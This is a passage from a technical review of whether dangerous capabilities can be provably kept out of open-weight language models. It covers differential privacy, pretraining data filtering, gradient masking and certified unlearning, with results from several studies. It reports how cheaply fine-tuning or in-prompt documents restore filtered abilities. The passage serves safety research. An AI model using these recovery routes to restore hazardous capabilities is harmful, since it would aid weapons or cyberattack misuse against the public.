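A secret that occurs in many files needs more noise to protect it, and the secret that needs the most noise determines the level for the whole training run. Ganesh and colleagues therefore limit repetition before training. They give each file a weight between 0 and 1, which determines how often it is sampled during training. They use linear programming to make the total weight as large as possible while capping the combined weight of the files that contain each secret. The cap is higher for secrets that the company is more willing to expose.

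To test this, they trained on 1.7 million abstracts of scientific papers and used 100,000 fairly rare words as stand-ins for secrets. Each word occurred in about 50 to 100 abstracts. They aimed to keep *r* between 0.0002 and 0.001 when *p* was one in ten billion. Their method needed about one-eighth of the noise that DP-SGD on the full dataset needed for the same target, and its test loss was about 7.5% lower.

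Those gains came from limiting repetition. The experiment let abstracts containing a secret differ in any way, so it did not use the option to vary only the secret part. The model was also very small, and Ganesh and colleagues calculated the noise for both methods as if they had ten times as much data, so the noise was a tenth of what their actual dataset required. The comparison between the methods may still be fair, but the absolute results are optimistic.

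To use secret protection, a developer needs to know what the secrets are and where each one occurs. Ganesh and colleagues call this perhaps the most challenging part. For computer code, they suggest following the links between software libraries, checking which teams can open a file, and looking at who has edited it. They didn't test these ideas, because datasets with real business secrets can't be made public.

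Parts of some dangerous capabilities could go on such a list. A working exploit for one program and the genetic sequence of a particular modified virus both have definite content that an outsider would be unlikely to guess, and a developer could search the training data for copies. But no one could write down and search for the ability to work out why a cell culture keeps failing, or to notice the kind of mistake that makes software vulnerable. A model might acquire such an ability from thousands of documents that are harmless individually.

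Reconstruction is also the wrong test for many attacks. Secret protection limits the chance of finding one correct answer, but there may be many ways to make something dangerous, and an attacker needs only one. If a model can't reproduce a particular laboratory protocol but can devise another that works, the attacker succeeds even though the guarantee holds.

### Knowledge that permitted data supply

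Even a complete list of secrets wouldn't cover what a model can infer. In another experiment, Ganesh and colleagues trained language models with different amounts of noise and tried to extract passages from the training data. A small amount of noise prevented most of the memorisation, but some remained even with more noise. They attributed the remaining cases mainly to generalisation. For example, a model given "12345" continued with "6789". Removing one sequence from the training data wouldn't change this, because the pattern occurs in many others.

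Personal information raises the same problem, as with the smoker whose insurance premium rose. In *When is Differentially Private Finetuning Private?*, Rinberg and Pawelczyk argue that an ε for private fine-tuning means less when the fine-tuning data resemble the data the model has already learned from, and that more capable models make this worse. As evidence, they cite a test in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were asked for email addresses from a well-known collection of company emails. Without any example addresses in the prompt, GPT-4 was right in about 6% to 21% of cases, depending on the wording, and GPT-3.5 in about 0.2% to 5%. This is only suggestive, since both models may have memorised some of the addresses. Rinberg and Pawelczyk wrote a position paper and left the experiments that would test their argument to future research.

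Adding noise at a later stage doesn't remove such knowledge either. Ramesh and colleagues found that private fine-tuning left the facts a model had learned in ordinary pretraining largely intact.

For a domain-level guarantee, inference from permitted data raises p_ref. Suppose, as an invented example, that an attack works on 2% of small models trained without virology but on 50% of large ones, because the large models infer more virology from cell biology, chemistry and general medicine. At ε = 1, the limit on the attack's success would rise from 5.4% to 82% with no change in the guarantee. Virology documents that the developer fails to label also raise p_ref, because they stay in the permitted data and the reference model learns from them.

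A developer could lower p_ref by making the domain larger. For virology, the domain might have to include parts of immunology, genetics and vaccine research. Each addition would make the model a worse starting point for an attacker but also less useful to everyone else, and differential privacy provides no way to decide how large the domain should be.

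## Does keeping dangerous data out of training give a guarantee?

Data filtering means removing text on a dangerous subject before training. A filter that removed everything on the subject would give an exact guarantee, because the released model would be the reference model. Real filters miss some of the text, and a model can learn part of the subject from text that a filter is right to keep. Even so, filtering has survived fine-tuning better than most safeguards added after training. But in the models researchers have tested, undoing it takes less than $100 of computation.

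### What a perfect filter would promise

Deleting all virology data before training is the extreme case of a domain-level guarantee, with ε and δ both zero. Every attack is then as likely to succeed on the released model as on a reference model.

An imperfect filter gives the same guarantee for the documents it removes, provided it judges each document separately. It gives none for the documents it misses, because ordinary training has no proved limit on how much one document can change the weights. A filter that catches 99% of the virology documents therefore provides an ε of zero for those documents and no bound for the remaining 1%, so virology as a whole has no bound rather than a slightly larger ε.

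Even a perfect filter guarantees only that the released model is as hard to teach as the reference model, which may not be very hard to teach. The clearest evidence comes from protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words. Biologists have already labelled proteins by the organism they come from, so a developer can filter them far more accurately than text. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed every protein labelled as viral, along with close relatives from other organisms, and trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. The filtered models predicted viral proteins worse than unfiltered models of the same size did, and predicted other proteins about equally well.

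Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins until they matched the unfiltered ones. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on a single H100 chip, which would cost $47 to $79 to rent. The fine-tuning used at most 1.4 billion tokens, compared with about 315 billion in pretraining. The filter was close to perfect, so the guarantee was close to exact, but it gave very little protection against anyone with $80 and access to a public protein database. The cost rises with model size. The 650-million-parameter model needed less than a third as much computation as the largest one, and Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could become a real obstacle for much larger models.

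### Why text filters miss things

A filter's recall is the share of hazardous documents that it removes, and its precision is the share of removed documents that are hazardous. Shilov and colleagues report a recall of 98% and a precision of 44% for the biology filter from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). At those rates, a filter that removes 1,000 documents removes 560 harmless ones and leaves about 9 hazardous ones in the data. If a web collection contained a million hazardous documents, 20,000 would remain.

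A developer can raise recall by removing anything even slightly suspicious, but this also removes more harmless text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, measured this trade-off using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their filters removed from 3% to 50% of all tokens. The more aggressive filters came closer to removing medicine while keeping everything else, provided the model was large enough to learn the other subjects from less text, but they also made the models worse at everything. Rathi and Radford also deliberately corrupted some of the labels from their best classifier, which already mislabelled about 11% of tokens. Raising that error rate even a little made filtering much less effective.

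Hazardous material also appears inside documents that are mostly about something else. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English web pages, some of which quoted a sentence or two of French, and the model learned basic French. A filter that works on whole documents has to delete the page or keep the quotation. Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual medical tokens. In one version, the tokens stay in the model's input but the model isn't trained to predict them. In another, a placeholder replaces them.

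With its medical tokens replaced in training, a 1.8-billion-parameter model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. Filtering whole documents had the same effect as cutting the computation by a factor of about 30. The token-filtered model scored near chance on medical exams and almost always misused medical words, in one answer describing bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

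The factor of 7,000 describes the model before any attack, so it doesn't measure how hard the capability is to recover. When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the 1.8-billion-parameter models on medical papers, the model with placeholders needed 13 times as much text to match the unfiltered model as one treated with RMU did, while the model trained on filtered documents needed only 1.5 times as much as the RMU model. In the Wikipedia experiment by Shilov and colleagues, filtering out biology articles had an advantage over RMU of a factor of about 6.5. How much filtering helps evidently depends a lot on the subject, the filter and the attack.

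People also disagree about what a filter should remove. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) points out that hazardous and harmless knowledge share vocabulary, concepts and causal structure, so searching for keywords doesn't separate them. Even with excellent labels, Maiwald and colleagues had to choose between removing only proteins from viruses that infect humans (0.11% of the database) and removing all viral proteins and their relatives (4.8%). The wider filter damaged the 650-million-parameter model's viral predictions about 1.6 times as much as the narrower one.

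*Mark, Don't Erase* proposes leaving the hazardous sentences in the data and putting a special marker in front of each. This keeps useful science in the data, but for an open-weight model it loses the main advantage of filtering, because the hazardous knowledge goes into the weights.

### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien and colleagues tested a two-stage filter on language models with 6.9 billion parameters, which they trained from scratch. The first stage flagged any training document containing two or more key terms from a list. A large language model had extracted these terms from the 24,453 documents that WMDP's creators had collected as examples of hazardous biology. In the second stage, a small text classifier estimated whether each flagged document was really about the hazardous topics. More than 90% of documents needed only the first stage, which takes little computation, so running the classifier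 on the rest took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

Each model saw 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens with a larger share of instructional and scientific material. O'Brien and colleagues compared an unfiltered model with versions that used two strengths of filter:

| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger filter | Removed every document with two or more key terms (8.42%) | Did the same (9.36%) |
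| Weaker filter | Same as the stronger filter | Removed only documents that the classifier also flagged (4.96%) |

In the second phase, the classifier cleared nearly half of the documents that the key terms had caught, so the stronger filter probably discarded a lot of harmless science. The filtered models still did no worse overall than the unfiltered model on tests of common sense, reading and general knowledge outside biology. But they trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered model, partly by repeating some of the remaining text, so these scores don't show how filtering would affect performance if a developer had no spare data.

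Measuring the hazardous knowledge was harder. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions. They therefore dropped every question that three other language models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a second test of 1,076 questions in which the model never sees the options together and the testers compare the probability it assigns to each answer. The filtered models performed at chance on this test. On the multiple-choice questions, they scored above chance but below the unfiltered model.

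Rosati, Zeng and colleagues' filtered model scored 0.476 after 510 steps. This is barely above the score from simply picking the longest answer, so the model may have learned little biology.

O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on WMDP's hazardous documents, in two passes totalling 305 million tokens and about 10,000 steps. They ran the attack four times, twice adjusting all the weights and twice adjusting only a small number of added ones. For comparison, they attacked unfiltered models protected by circuit breaking, a method applied after training that scrambles a model's internal activity on hazardous text, much as RMU does. The filtered models withstood the attacks more than ten times as long.

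A gentler test may be more informative about what the weights contain. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, with no hazardous biology in it, the knowledge that circuit breaking had suppressed soon came back, but the filtered models' scores did not change. Training on unrelated text can expose hidden knowledge without supplying missing facts, so the unchanged scores are good evidence that most of the knowledge was absent from the filtered models.

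Ten thousand steps is still a small amount of training. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one full attack would take about 10 hours on an H200 chip and cost roughly $50. The data might cost far more. WMDP's datasets and questions cost over $200,000, and a collection of truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble because it would take rarer expertise. It is unknown how good such a collection would have to be for an attack to work. Viral proteins don't present this problem, since most of the useful sequences are already public.

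O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models false biology rather than only leaving them ignorant. They had a language model rewrite the hazardous papers with errors and mixed the results into the second phase of training. At best, this slightly slowed later relearning, and it often raised the models' scores on hazardous biology. The researchers suspect that the false papers familiarised the models with the subject's vocabulary, which helped them guess.

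### Dangerous text in the prompt

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked each question with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract, because filtering had removed facts about biology but not the models' ability to read.

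Circuit breaking resisted this attack much better, because it disrupts the processing of hazardous text wherever the text comes from. A model with both protections resisted more kinds of attack than a model with either one alone. But when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models and then supplied the abstracts, every combination of defences failed.

They note that a model that repeats what a paper says adds little, because an attacker who can find the right paper could read it themselves. That is fair for a single fact, but less reassuring for a project that draws on hundreds of technical papers. The hard part of such a project is understanding and combining the papers, and a model that is good at reading technical papers could help a great deal with that.

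Filtering can also be combined with refusal training, but the result depends on the kind of filter. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained on data with medical tokens replaced refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing ordinary questions notably more often. The model trained on data with medical documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

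### Selective gradient masking

Gradient routing takes a different approach to imperfect labels. The developer trains on the dangerous text but steers what the model learns from it into one part of the network, then deletes that part. Shilov and colleagues developed a version called selective gradient masking, and tested it by removing biology from a model trained on English Wikipedia. It works like this:

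1. Reserve a small part of every layer for biology. Shilov and colleagues reserved 1 of 32 attention heads, which move information between words, and 64 of 4,096 hidden units, which process each word separately.
2. Sort the training text into three groups: text that is clearly biology, text that clearly isn't, and text with no reliable label. In the experiment, 90% of the articles not labelled as biology went into the unlabelled group.
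3. On biology text, run the whole network and compute the gradients as usual, but set them to zero for every parameter outside the reserved part. Only the reserved part learns from this text.
4. On text that clearly isn't biology, switch the reserved part off, so that the rest of the network learns to manage without it.
5. On unlabelled text, train the whole network normally.
6. When training ends, set all the reserved parameters to zero.

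If the labels miss an article about enzymes, it goes into the unlabelled group. With ordinary filtering, the whole network would learn from it. Here, the reserved part has already become the network's main source of biology knowledge, so it contributes most to predicting the article and receives most of the correction. Deleting the reserved part later removes most of what the article taught. Earlier researchers had conjectured this effect, which they called absorption. Shilov and colleagues measured the gradients and found direct signs of it, with unlabelled text on the target subject mainly changing the reserved parameters.

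They also measured how much knowledge leaks into the rest of the network, which is not deleted. They trained a smaller model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the language to remove, and left 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled. After deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen about 965,000 Spanish tokens, so in effect only about 0.7% of the unlabelled text had leaked. With filtering, the model would have learned from all 144 million tokens. Leakage decreased with model size between 8 and 64 million parameters.

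On Wikipedia, they fine-tuned each model on a mixture that was half biology and counted the biology tokens it needed to catch up with an unfiltered model:

| Method | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million |
| Also filtering out medicine, chemistry and environment | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

Masking matched the strictest filter while keeping much of the medicine and chemistry that the filter removed. The two were about equally hard to undo, since the difference between 85 and 92 million tokens is only 25 fine-tuning steps. Masking also slowed learning on general subjects by about 5% or 6%. This slower learning may explain part of its resistance, because a filtered model whose training was stopped early, at the same level of general ability, recovered at a similar rate in the later stages of fine-tuning.

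The Wikipedia model had 254 million parameters, too few to give meaningful results on a test like WMDP, so Shilov and colleagues had to judge it by how well it predicted biology text. Biology also made up 3.7% of the training tokens, probably a much larger share than weapons-related text would have in a real training set, so the reserved part had plenty of text to train on.

Masking doesn't give the exact guarantee that filtering gives for the documents it removes. Labelled biology text shapes the reserved parameters, which are active during training on unlabelled text and affect the gradients of all the others. The labelled text can therefore influence the rest of the network indirectly, even if every label is correct. Shilov and colleagues measured this leakage, but nobody has proved a limit on it.

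A later method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules, extends the idea to larger models and several subjects at once. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) added small modules to each layer and trained separate sets on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A provider can switch each set on for approved users and off for everyone else. One training run replaces five filtered ones and uses a fifth of the compute. The results were close to those of filtering in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and far better when many labels were missing.

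This method is further from an exact guarantee than masking is. In an 800-million-parameter version, text labelled as dangerous updated the shared parameters half the time, by design, because this helps the modules learn. The fine-tuning attack on the model used only about half a million tokens, which Roland and colleagues say represents an attacker with limited means. They expect a larger effort to recover some of the removed ability.

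### What developers filter

Many developers now say they filter pretraining data, but few explain how. In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading companies mentioned filtering for harmful content, but none of them said exactly what or how much they had removed, or how they had checked that the filtering worked. Some filtering also has little to do with weapons or hacking. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, sexual content and personal data, and leaves filters for specific harms to future models.

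Developers of biological models have been more specific. Maiwald and colleagues report that Evo 2, a genome model, was trained without data on viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. The open version of ESM3, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins, which made it substantially worse at predicting the effects of mutations in such proteins.

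The most prominent recent case is Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about 3 trillion parameters that the Chinese company Moonshot announced in October 2026. Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training text and from the tasks it used for reinforcement learning, but kept general coding, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's own test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws:

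| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Filtering the training data doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the model's success rate was still nearly 48 percentage points higher than its predecessor's. Without filtering, the gain would have been 57 points, so filtering prevented only about a sixth of the improvement.

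Moonshot said it aimed only to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By its own figures it succeeded on this test, since the unfiltered version would have beaten DeepSeek's model and the released version doesn't. The 81% is the score before anyone fine-tunes the weights on the material Moonshot left out.

The filter may have had little effect partly because it came late. Moonshot's Kimi blog describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, built with much more reinforcement learning. The filter therefore couldn't remove what K3 had already learned about hacking in pretraining, which makes this case a poor test of filtering from the start.

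### Why facts may be easier to filter than skills

The other likely reason is that breaking into software depends heavily on general skill. A model has to read code, spot a possible flaw, write a program to test it, and try again when the test fails. It can learn all of this from ordinary programming data. Moonshot deliberately kept its coding data, and K3.1 Pro improved at coding in general.

Much of the biology in WMDP depends on knowing specific facts. For example, one question asks which mutations appeared when a strain of bird flu became able to spread through the air between mammals. A model that never read about the experiment has little chance of working out the answer, however well it reasons. By contrast, a sufficiently skilled reader can find a flaw in a program by examining its code.

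O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works on precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of the documents, but fails on tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply with harmful requests. In other researchers' experiments, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into producing it, perhaps because they had learned less about what to avoid. Hacking doesn't fit neatly into either category because it needs some specialised knowledge and a great deal of general skill.

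The protein models allow a more controlled comparison. Filtering hurt predictions of how a mutation affects a virus's fitness more than predictions of how it affects a protein's stability, perhaps because stability depends on physical principles that a model can learn from any protein, while fitness depends more on how particular viruses live. Maiwald and colleagues also fine-tuned the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins only. Its score on viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214, where 1 is a perfect ranking, which closed 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model. An attacker could therefore recover part of this ability using only data that the filter permits. An unfiltered model given the same fine-tuning still scored 0.091 higher, so the recovery was incomplete.

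Even perfect filtering removes little of a skill when a model can learn most of it from the permitted data. Roland and colleagues trained small models on children's stories, leaving out certain topics. On stories about deadlines, a model that had never seen one did as well as a model trained on all the topics had done 65% of the way through its training. Most of what a model needs to learn for these stories, such as grammar and plot, also appears in stories about other topics.

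Maiwald and colleagues, Rathi and Radford, and Roland and colleagues all found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widens with size. In the protein models, both kinds improved, but the unfiltered ones improved faster. Between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, the unfiltered model's score on viral mutations rose by 0.196 and the filtered model's by 0.071. A wider gap therefore doesn't show that filtering becomes safer as models grow, because an attacker cares about what the released model can do.

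The trend might also reverse. Rathi and Radford warn that sufficiently capable models could learn a dangerous ability from the few examples that slip past a filter, or from a handful supplied in a prompt. Their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, less than a thousandth the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

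## Can removal after training be certified?

Certified unlearning means editing a trained model and proving that the result is nearly indistinguishable from a model that never saw the deleted data. Researchers have done this for small neural networks and, more loosely, for data that larger models saw only in fine-tuning. So far, the only way to certify the removal of pretraining data from a large language model is to retrain the model without it. A certificate also covers only the deleted documents, and the model may still learn the ability an attacker wants from those that remain.

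### What the certificate promises

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, adapted the definition from differential privacy for the removal of a single record. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, use a version that covers any chosen part of the data. Let D be the training data, F the part to delete, A the training procedure and U the unlearning procedure. U receives the trained model, the data and the list of deletions. It has an (ε, δ) certificate if some reference procedure R, which never sees F, satisfies the following for every F and every set S of possible models:

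Pr[U(A(D), D, F) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[R(D without F) ∈ S] + δ

The inequality must also hold with the two procedures swapped.

Differential privacy (DP) has to hide every record in advance, because the developer doesn't know which one will matter. With certified unlearning, the developer can wait for a request and choose the noise once they know which records to remove. A single ε covers all of F, whether F is one document or a tenth of the data, while a DP guarantee weakens with each extra record it must cover. When Koloskova and colleagues deleted part of CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, their method reached 60% accuracy with ε = 1. DP-SGD never passed 20%, even with a far looser ε of 50 for the group.

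Removal can be easy to certify even for a model that provides no privacy. Guo and colleagues give the example of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores its training examples and compares new cases with them, so deleting a stored example removes it completely.

Edited weights can be very close to the retrained ones and still reveal that a deleted record was in the training data. Guo and colleagues describe a linear model in which each record controls its own weight, and that weight is exactly zero if the record was absent. If an edit shrinks the weight to 0.001, an observer can still tell that the record was there. This is why nearly all certificates short of retraining depend on noise. However, Mu and Klabjan (2024) point out in *Rewind-to-Delete* that a developer who always released random weights would satisfy the definition but have a useless model.

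Because the definition covers every set of models, the certificate still holds after fine-tuning, as a DP guarantee does. But it assumes that the attacker has only the edited model. Mu and Klabjan removed some people's photographs from a face classifier and tried to tell those photographs from ones never used in training. After complete retraining, an attack that used only the new model scored 0.50, which is chance. An attack that also used the original model scored 0.81, where 1 is perfect. Someone who wants a dangerous ability wouldn't need to compare the two models, since the original still has it. Certified removal therefore has to happen before open weights are released.

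### Retraining only part of the model

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) introduces SISA, a training method that reduces the computation needed to retrain after a deletion. SISA divides the data into separate shards, trains one model on each, and combines their predictions by vote. Within a shard, the data are added in slices, and the developer saves the weights before each new slice. To delete a record, the developer returns the affected model to the last save before that record was added and retrains it from there without the record. This removal is exact, with ε and δ both zero, and requires no assumption about the loss.

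With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA handled eight deletions from a set of shopping records 4.6 times as fast as full retraining. On ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs, it was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 deletions, and accuracy fell by 19 percentage points because each model had seen so little data. (Starting from an already trained model reduced the loss to about 2 points.)

Sharding reduces retraining only when there are few deletions. Bourtoule and colleagues estimate that it stops helping once there are about three times as many deletion requests as shards. If thousands of virology papers were scattered at random, every shard would contain some, so the developer would have to retrain everything. Bourtoule and colleagues suggest grouping records that people are likely to want deleted in the same shards. That would work for virology too, but a developer who could identify the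 papers in advance could also have filtered them out before training.

### Noise for convex models

A loss is convex if it is shaped like a bowl, so that training has a single lowest point to find. This holds for some simple models, such as logistic regression. Deleting a record moves the lowest point slightly, and Guo and colleagues estimate the move with one step of Newton's method:

new weights = old weights + H⁻¹Δ

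Δ is the deleted record's contribution to the gradient, and H is a table of second derivatives that describes how the bowl curves. The step lands only approximately on the new lowest point, but a theorem bounds the remaining error, which shrinks as the dataset grows. A random term that the developer added to the loss during training hides this error.

Neither part of this applies to a language model. The model's loss has many minima, so there is no single point where retraining would have ended and no comparable limit on the error. H also has an entry for every pair of weights, or about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries for a model with 7 billion parameters.

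### Noisy fine-tuning and rewinding

Koloskova and colleagues avoid assumptions about the loss by clipping, much as DP-SGD does:

1. Shrink the trained weights if their overall length exceeds a limit C₀.
2. Compute a gradient from the retained data only, clip it to length C₁, and take a step.
3. Add Gaussian noise to every weight.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the certificate holds, then fine-tune normally on the retained data.

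Comparing two runs, one from the original model and one from a model trained without F, shows why this works. After clipping, the two starting points are at most 2C₀ apart, and each update with step size γ can move the runs at most another 2γC₁ apart. Once enough noise has built up relative to that distance, nobody can reliably tell which model a run started from.

The method adds noise to every weight, so the length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of weights. One test used a network with 20,000 parameters, a noise level of 0.25 and a clipping threshold C₀ of 20. Each addition of noise had a length of about 35, which is more than that of the whole clipped model. At the same noise level, the length would be about 21,000 for a 7-billion-parameter model. Koloskova and colleagues list this dependence on model size as a limitation of their method.

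Accuracy in that test fell almost to zero during the noisy steps and then recovered quickly. On CIFAR-10, the method took 23 passes through the data to reach 50% accuracy, compared with 30 for retraining from scratch. Koloskova and colleagues think useful information from the original model survived the noise. This is doubtful for the run whose settings they give in full, because each noisy step also halved the existing weights, leaving about a billionth of the original after 30 steps. Some of the time saved may instead come from a better starting point than the usual random one.

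Mu and Klabjan's method, rewind-to-delete, returns to an earlier training checkpoint, continues training on the retained data, and adds noise once at the end. A longer rewind requires less noise. But the noise formula requires a limit G on the size of any gradient and a limit L on how sharply the gradient can change. Nobody knows how to calculate useful values of either for a large network, and Mu and Klabjan estimated both by sampling. Their proof also assumes that every training step uses the whole dataset, whereas their experiments used batches of 512 or 2,048 examples.

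Long training runs would be a problem even if L were known, because the formula contains a factor that compounds with every step. If the step size times L is only 0.001 and training lasts 100,000 steps, as VaultGemma's did, rewinding to the end of the first step still leaves this factor above 10⁴⁰, and only a complete restart brings it to zero.

Newer work tries to reduce the damage. *Less Noise, Same Certificate* (2026) calibrates the noise to the data the developer retains, and *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) builds on noisy fine-tuning. Still, the survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) reports that the formal tools that work at small scale have not been scaled up to language models.

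All of these methods also need the retained data. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) proves that this data is necessary for some learning methods, because different datasets can produce the same model but require different results after a deletion. For example, suppose a toy "model" stores only the largest number it has seen. It stores 5 whether it was trained on 3 and 5 or on 4 and 5. After 5 is deleted, it should store 3 in the first case and 4 in the second, but it contains nothing that distinguishes the two cases. So a company that downloads an open-weight model without its training data may be unable to certify a removal, however much computation it uses.

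### Preparing for deletion with DP2Unlearning

Al Mahmud, Jebreel and colleagues (2025), in *DP2Unlearning*, use differential privacy (DP) to prepare a language model for later deletions. The developer trains a base model with DP and saves a copy, then fine-tunes the model on all the data without DP to restore its quality, and deploys the result. When a deletion request arrives, the developer discards the deployed model and fine-tunes the saved base model on only the retained data. The deleted records have influenced the new model only through the DP training, so the DP bound still applies to them.

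The tests used two existing language models, Phi-1.5B and Llama2-7B, and 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. With ε = 1, each deletion took half as many passes through the data as retraining. After deleting 5% of the records, Llama2's overall score was 0.532, compared with 0.571 for retraining. But preparation took longer than ordinary training. For Phi, it took 57 minutes when a program randomly replaced informative phrases in the text and 91 minutes with DP-SGD, compared with 34 minutes for ordinary training. DP-SGD was too computationally demanding to run on Llama2.

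The guarantee is weaker than "ε = 1" suggests, because DP covers one record and each author had 20. Forgetting one author therefore raises ε to 20 under group privacy, and forgetting 5% of the data, or 200 records, raises it to 200, which gives no meaningful guarantee. The phrase-replacing version also leaves the other words in a record unchanged, so it can't hide them. Huang and Canonne (2023), in *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy*, proved matching upper and lower limits on how many records a DP-based method can, in general, delete before accuracy suffers.

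Phi also seems to have learned very little in the private stage. Its answers matched the correct ones slightly less well afterwards (0.42) than before (0.45), so nearly all the useful learning happened in the ordinary fine-tuning. The guarantee covers only the 4,000 new records, not anything Phi or Llama2 learned in pretraining, where a model would pick up most of its virology.

### An audit of unlearning methods

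*Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) adapts privacy audits to unlearning. The auditor divides candidate data into batches and picks half of them at random. The model is trained on the chosen half and then unlearns it, and is never trained on the other half. The auditor then guesses which batches were used in training, and how well it guesses gives a lower bound on ε.

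They tested image classifiers on CIFAR-100, deleting either random images or images from classes that were largely absent from the retained data. They also trained a small text model on Shakespeare and deleted the lines of 33 characters. These are the lower bounds for three methods without a valid certificate:

| Method | Random images | Mostly separate classes | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on retained data | 81.5 | 84 | 16.1 |
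| Training to get deleted data wrong, then fine-tuning | 79.5 | 86 | 0.17 |
| Newton-style step with noise | 142.5 | 10 | 4.2 |

The Newton-style method has a proof, but according to Sarmasarkar and colleagues, the proof requires a convex loss, which these networks don't have. This method left the clearest trace of the deleted data of any they tested. In the tests on mostly separate classes, heuristic methods could look successful because the models recognised only about 3% of the deleted images, but the audit could still tell which images the models had been trained on.

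The two certified methods, noisy fine-tuning and rewind-to-delete, gave very small audited bounds on CIFAR-100. Sarmasarkar and colleagues didn't test either method on text. For noisy fine-tuning, the bound was about zero at every setting, even with a certified ε of 100,000. A certificate that loose guarantees almost nothing, so the bound of zero there is better evidence that the audit is weak than that the method works. On a simple convex problem, where a tighter audit is possible, a certified ε of 10 gave an audited value of about 2.5.

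A comparison of 0 with 80 also overstates the difference between the certified and heuristic methods. The audit used 4,500 single-image batches for the heuristics but only six large batches for the certified methods, because smaller ones would have left too faint a trace. With six batches and 100 runs, even an auditor who guessed everything correctly could have reported a bound of only about 3.2. The actual result was far below that, so the certified methods did hide the deleted data from this attack. The main test also assumes δ = 0, and at the settings used for the heuristics, allowing a δ of even 10⁻¹⁰ would make its bounds meaningless.

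Most unlearning methods for language models don't try to certify removal. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, found that none of the methods they reviewed made a model equivalent to one retrained without the data. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, propose that providers at least give users evidence of deletion: a measured difference between the original and edited models on the deleted text. This shows that the model changed, but not that the information is gone. Their system still uses the original model to draft answers and rejects drafts that draw on deleted material, so it would offer no protection once someone had the weights.

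### From deleted documents to lost abilities

A certificate would fix the main fault of methods such as RMU, which is that models can quickly relearn the dangerous capabilities removed from them. Like a DP bound, a certificate also covers learning speed, so a model with a small ε and δ could relearn the deleted material at most slightly faster than the reference model learns it.

But the certificate compares the model with one trained on all the other data, which may teach the same ability. In the CIFAR-100 results, after heuristic methods had deleted 4,500 random images, the models still recognised 59% of them, not much more than the 54% they managed on images they had never seen. Perfect unlearning would also have kept most of that ability, because the retained images show the same kinds of object. Similarly, a developer who deletes 1,000 virology papers and keeps 50,000 should expect the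 model to retain most of its ability in virology.

Certified removal can eliminate the ability only if F contains everything that teaches it, so the developer still faces the labelling problem of pretraining filters. If a developer discovers a filter's mistakes after training, certified removal could correct them with less compute than retraining. At present the saving is small. In the CIFAR-100 test, Koloskova and colleagues needed 32 passes through the data, compared with 34 for retraining, and they edited only the last few layers of the network.

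Shankar and colleagues argue that hazardous knowledge requires "true forgetting", meaning equivalence to a model retrained without the hazardous data. This may not be enough for open-weight models, because a retrained model can still be easy to teach, as Maiwald and colleagues found with protein models trained without viral data.

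## Can the effort of regaining a capability be bounded from below?

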